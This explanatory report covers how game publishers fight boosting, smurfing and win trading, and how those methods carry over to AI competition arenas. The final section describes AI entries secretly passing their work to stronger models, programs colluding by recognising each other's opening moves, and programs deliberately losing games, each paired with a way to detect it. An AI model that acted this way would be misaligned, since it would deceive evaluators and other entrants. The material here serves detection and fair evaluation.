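Valorant's phone check applies to high-ranked players and to anyone whose account seems to have more than one user. Dot Esports reports that Riot introduced it in the Americas and Korea first for shared accounts, then for everyone ranked Ascendant or above. Riot extended it to the European server region in January 2026, according to Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 12.01* (2026). Riot Games' *Riot Mobile Verification Beta* explains that top players do the most damage when they smurf and are more likely to trade wins.

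The check requires players to link a phone to the account once. This should stop most account thieves, but a customer who has paid for a boost has a strong incentive to complete the check for the booster. The check also doesn't stop players from using several accounts without sharing them, and Riot doesn't intend it to.

Riot plans to go further and require a TPM 2.0, a security chip that can prove which computer is connecting. A banned player would then need new hardware as well as a new account. But *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2* (Yuen, Thomson and Don, 2020) points out that hardware, like an account, can pass from one person to another.

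### Limits on choosing partners

Boosters and win traders benefit from choosing their teammates. Riot Games previously barred players in League's top ranks from entering the main ranked queue in pairs because of concerns about rank manipulation. In its */dev* post on the 2026 season, Riot announced that pairs could return in most regions because it could now detect boosting well enough.

In late April 2026, Riot reset the ratings of all top-ranked players in six regions. rft.gg's *RIOT RESET SOLOQ LADDER* (2026) lists high-ranking pairs and changes to role assignment among the causes of the reset. The reset therefore shows that pairs can disrupt a ladder, but it is not evidence that players used them to cheat.

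A ban on pairs doesn't fully prevent this kind of manipulation either. It makes it harder for the three friends in the earlier example to land in the same match, but they may still do so by queuing separately. If they do, random assignment puts two of them against the third five times out of six, and they can arrange the result as before.

Another loophole was to keep a low rating in a second ranked mode. A player ranked Master when playing alone could be ranked only Gold when playing with friends, and dominate those matches. Since 2026, Riot has brought the ratings in the two modes closer together.

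### Rating strong newcomers faster

Smurfs spoil fewer games when their ratings become accurate sooner. *Analysis of player's in-game performance vs rating* (2013), a study of the team game Heroes of Newerth, attributed the persistence of smurfing to slow placement.

Many games use TrueSkill, a rating system developed at Microsoft. It gives each player an estimated strength and an uncertainty, σ, which shrinks as they play. After a one-on-one game, each player's estimate moves by

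(σ² / c) × v

where c combines both players' uncertainty with the ordinary luck of a game, and v is larger when the result is more surprising. With the usual settings, a newcomer starts with an estimate of 25 and a σ of 8.3. If they beat an established player who also has an estimate of 25 but a σ of 1, then c is about 10.3 and v is 0.8. The newcomer gains 5.4 points, while the opponent loses less than 0.1. The smurf's victims therefore lose much less than under Elo with the same K for everyone.

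According to Microsoft, classic TrueSkill uses only the final standings of a match. *TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) adds five other kinds of information:

- how many kills a player scored
- whether they played in a group that had formed beforehand
- how much experience they have
- how often they quit
- how good they are in the game's other modes

Kill counts help distinguish a booster from the player being boosted on the same winning team, and results in other game modes can help identify a strong player on their first day in a new mode. On past matches of the shooter Halo 5, the system predicted the winner 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. The test measured accuracy on ordinary matches, not resistance to cheating.

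Riot Games' */dev* (2025) post on boosters reports tests of TrueSkill 2 in League. Strong players reached the right opponents after about five games, three times faster than under the existing system, but the tests covered only unranked matches. *QuickSkill* (2022) trains a neural network to predict the rating at which a new player will eventually settle. The network learns from players' later ratings, so a player who keeps losing on purpose would give it a false example.

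Ratings that use more information also give players more to manipulate. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Series 2* (2024) describes "reverse boosting", in which players lower their measured skill to get easier matches. If the measure is kills per death and it counts self-inflicted deaths, players can lower their score by killing their own characters. Counting only deaths caused by enemies prevents this, but then a player with ten kills and one death gets the same score whether they played the full match or only its last minute.

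The rule that moves uncertain ratings faster can itself be exploited. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes how this happens in systems that give inconsistent players larger rating changes. A player can lose badly on purpose to appear inconsistent, then win back more rating points than they lost. The paper presents an alternative system and proves that, with everyone else's results fixed, doing worse in a past contest can never raise a player's current rating. This protects the top of the ranking but doesn't deter smurfs, who want a low rating.

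### Recognising a change of player

Riot detects boosting partly from sudden jumps in the hidden rating it uses to choose opponents. If a Silver-ranked account starts playing at Master level, several ranks higher, someone else is probably using it. Riot combines these rating jumps with data about hardware and behaviour. It does not treat a shared internet address as proof, since many people play in internet cafés.

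Outside researchers have less data to work with. Lee and Kim (2026), in *You Are Not My Teammate*, collected match records for 100 League of Legends accounts in Korea. For each account, they compared 20 matches with the next five on 12 features, such as the choice of characters, the positions played and how quickly the player gathered resources. They used the distance between the two sets of matches as a suspicion score.

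Lee and Kim flagged the 15 accounts that scored above 4.62, where the distribution seemed to bend. Nobody knew whether those accounts had changed hands, so they could not measure how many flags were false. If Riot's 9% figure applied to all the accounts in the study, at least six of the 15 flags would have been false. To test detection, they asked ten account owners to change their playing style for at least five matches, and the method caught eight of them.

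That 80% probably overstates how well the method would catch real boosters, because the volunteers had instructions to play differently. The average distance between two different accounts was about 4.5 over 20 matches and 5.2 over five. The threshold of 4.62 lies within this range, so the method could miss many real changes of player. Lee and Kim also warn that if a booster plays long enough, the booster's style becomes the account's normal style.

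Yuen and colleagues tried to tell whether the same person had played two Dota 2 matches. They compared mouse movements, game statistics and the items players bought first in 356 matches by 93 players, who all controlled the same character. Their best model, which combined the predictions of many decision trees, was right 95% of the time on a set with equal numbers of same-player and different-player pairs.

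One weakness of the labels is that they were based on the assumption that only one person used each account. The accuracy would also be much less impressive in a search for a banned player. If the model wrongly matches 5% of pairs of accounts that belong to different players, comparing a banned player's account with 100,000 others would produce about 5,000 false matches.

### Repeated pairings

Win traders have to meet more often than they would by chance. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) looked for pairs that did, in a game where 20 teams fight until one is left. The researchers, some of whom worked for the publisher Electronic Arts, used two tournament datasets with over 157,000 matches in total.

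They first narrowed the data to opponents who had met several times within two or three days. For each pair, they measured how close together the players started, how close their teams finished, how many matches in a row they shared, and whether they had also played as teammates. An isolation forest algorithm then repeatedly split the pairs at random values of these measures. Unusual pairs end up alone after fewer splits, so the algorithm scores them as more suspicious.

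The algorithm flagged 288 pairs in one dataset and 56 in the other. The game's designers examined the 20 most suspicious pairs in each and judged 14 and 16 of them, respectively, to be colluding. Their judgment was not an independent check, because they relied mainly on repeated matches and close finishes, which the algorithm also used. The study couldn't measure how many colluders the algorithm missed, because the designers had identified fewer than 100 before it began.

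Greige and colleagues calculate that two random teams have a 4.7% chance of finishing next to each other in the top ten. The chance that this happens in exactly three of five matches is about 0.09%, so among 110,000 pairs with five matches each, about 100 would do it by luck. The researchers therefore use the score only to decide whom to investigate. Reviewing a clear case takes a designer about three minutes.

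Records of wins and losses can also reveal deliberate losing. The Heroes of Newerth study compared players' kills and deaths with their wins and losses, and found signs that planned groups were lowering their ratings. A player who wins most fights but loses most matches is worth investigating.

### Returning lost points

Since early 2025, Riot has refunded ranking points to League players who lost them in a match with a cheater, and it later extended the refunds to matches with boosters. It also tells players when it acts on their reports, which probably encourages more reporting.

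Refunding points lost to a booster can inflate the ladder's ratings. If five players each lost 20 points to a team with a booster, Riot returns 100 points but recovers only 20 from the boosted account. Unless it also takes points from the booster's four innocent teammates, the refund adds 80 points to the ladder. The refund also can't undo later effects, since the victims may already have played dozens of matches against opponents chosen using a wrong rating.

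### South Korea's law against boosting

South Korea has made boosting for profit a crime. Its National Assembly passed an amendment to the Game Industry Promotion Act in December 2018, and the amendment took effect six months later. Esports Tales' *Boosting is a crime* gives the maximum penalty as two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, then about $18,000.

The law covers services that help people acquire points or achievements in ways the game's operator has not approved, so what counts as a crime depends partly on the operator's own rules. It targets people who sell boosts, and one supporter in the assembly hoped it would also make advertisements for boosts illegal. It does not clearly apply to friends who trade wins without payment.

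No count of prosecutions or convictions is readily available, so it is unclear whether the law has deterred anyone. Lee and Kim, who collected their data in Korea more than six years after the law came into force, still describe boosting as a major threat to fair competition.

### False bans, privacy and adaptation

Riot says wrongful bans should be incredibly rare and lets players appeal, but its FAQ gives no error rate. If 99% of its 296,416 penalties were correct, almost 3,000 accounts would have been penalized wrongly. Linking a player's accounts makes each mistake more serious, because the player can lose all of them.

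Hardware bans can also affect the wrong person. *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU* (Litchfield, 2026) reports a complaint from someone who had bought a used processor. *Riot Says VALORANT Hardware Bans Don't Spread* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Riot's anti-cheat lead denied that a ban could spread from one computer part to others. Even if he is right, buyers can't easily find out whether a used part carries a ban.

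Riot collects much of its evidence through Vanguard, anti-cheat software that runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A cheat running there can hide from less privileged software. But players have to trust Riot with deep access to their computers, and a flaw in Vanguard could be more dangerous than one in an ordinary program. Riot's anti-cheat lead, who writes as mirageofpenguins, conceded in */dev* that the decision to add Vanguard to League was "certainly divisive".

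The argument became personal when Vanguard first appeared. *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (secret club, 2020) reports that its author, a security researcher, faced minor harassment after a Reddit user pointed out that the researcher had taken part in Riot's programme of rewards for finding security flaws.

Cheats also keep trying. Riot Games' */dev* review of Vanguard's results in League reports more than 175,000 bans and far fewer cheaters, but also describes people who lost one account after another while testing the system. Boosters could make their work harder to notice by winning slightly more often than the account's owner would, over a longer period. This would avoid sudden jumps in rating, but each boost would take more of the booster's time and so cost more.

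### What an AI arena can do differently

Game publishers make accounts hard to obtain because a person has to play on each one. An AI submitter can copy a program for free and run all the copies at once, so banning a program achieves almost nothing. Penalties have to apply to the submitter, as Valve's and Riot's penalties now apply to the owner of several accounts. Organisers also have to know who is behind every entry that can affect another entry's rating. If they check identities only when they award prizes, they can miss someone who entered a program just to help another entry, because that person never needs to claim a prize.

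The equivalent of boosting is an entry that secretly passes its work to a stronger model. Organisers can prevent this if they run the program themselves without network access. If the model stays on the submitter's servers, they can look for a change in behaviour, and they can collect much more data than Lee and Kim had. Suppose a model gives a certain answer to a prompt 70% of the time and its replacement gives it 50% of the time. After 200 repetitions with each, the difference would be about four times its standard error. A legitimate update could cause the same change, so submitters should have to announce updates.

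Smurfing is easier to deal with. A strong program under a new name can play 1,000 placement games against the organisers' reference programs before it meets other entries, which would reduce the standard error of its rating to about 11 Elo points. If the organisers keep the reference programs' ratings fixed, newcomers can't add points to the pool or take points from it, however weak or strong they are. No person has to play in the mismatched games. A program could still lose these games on purpose, but it gains little if the arena assigns its opponents and keeps testing it.

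Match records may show that one entry loses suspiciously often to another. Organisers can then rerun the match with a reference program of similar strength in place of the suspected partner, instead of asking a designer to judge the case. If the entry wins 20 of 100 games against the partner but 60 of 100 against the reference program, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. It could still come from the two opponents' different styles, so organisers should use several reference programs.

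Organisers could also set a trap like Valve's. If two programs seem to recognise each other by their opening moves, as the Southampton programs did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the organisers can enter a decoy that plays the same opening. If either program then starts losing to the decoy, that would suggest collusion, because an independent program would have no reason to do so.

Inspecting the entries also helps. Identical files are easy to find, and a copy with small random changes would still choose the same moves in most positions. Two honest teams that started from the same public model could look just as similar, so organisers should question teams with similar entries before banning them. Labs that sell access to their models may object because inspection gives the organisers access to something valuable, which is much the same reason players object to Vanguard.

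Mistakes are also easier to correct in AI competitions. An arena that calculates all ratings jointly from the full set of results can delete a dishonest entry's games and recalculate every rating. This also removes the indirect effects that remain after refunding rating points. A submitter who disputes a finding can ask for the games to be played again.

None of these methods work on human voters, because an arena can't rerun a person's vote under controlled conditions or inspect how they reached it. To screen voters, it still depends on the same imperfect tools as game publishers, such as phone checks and account histories.
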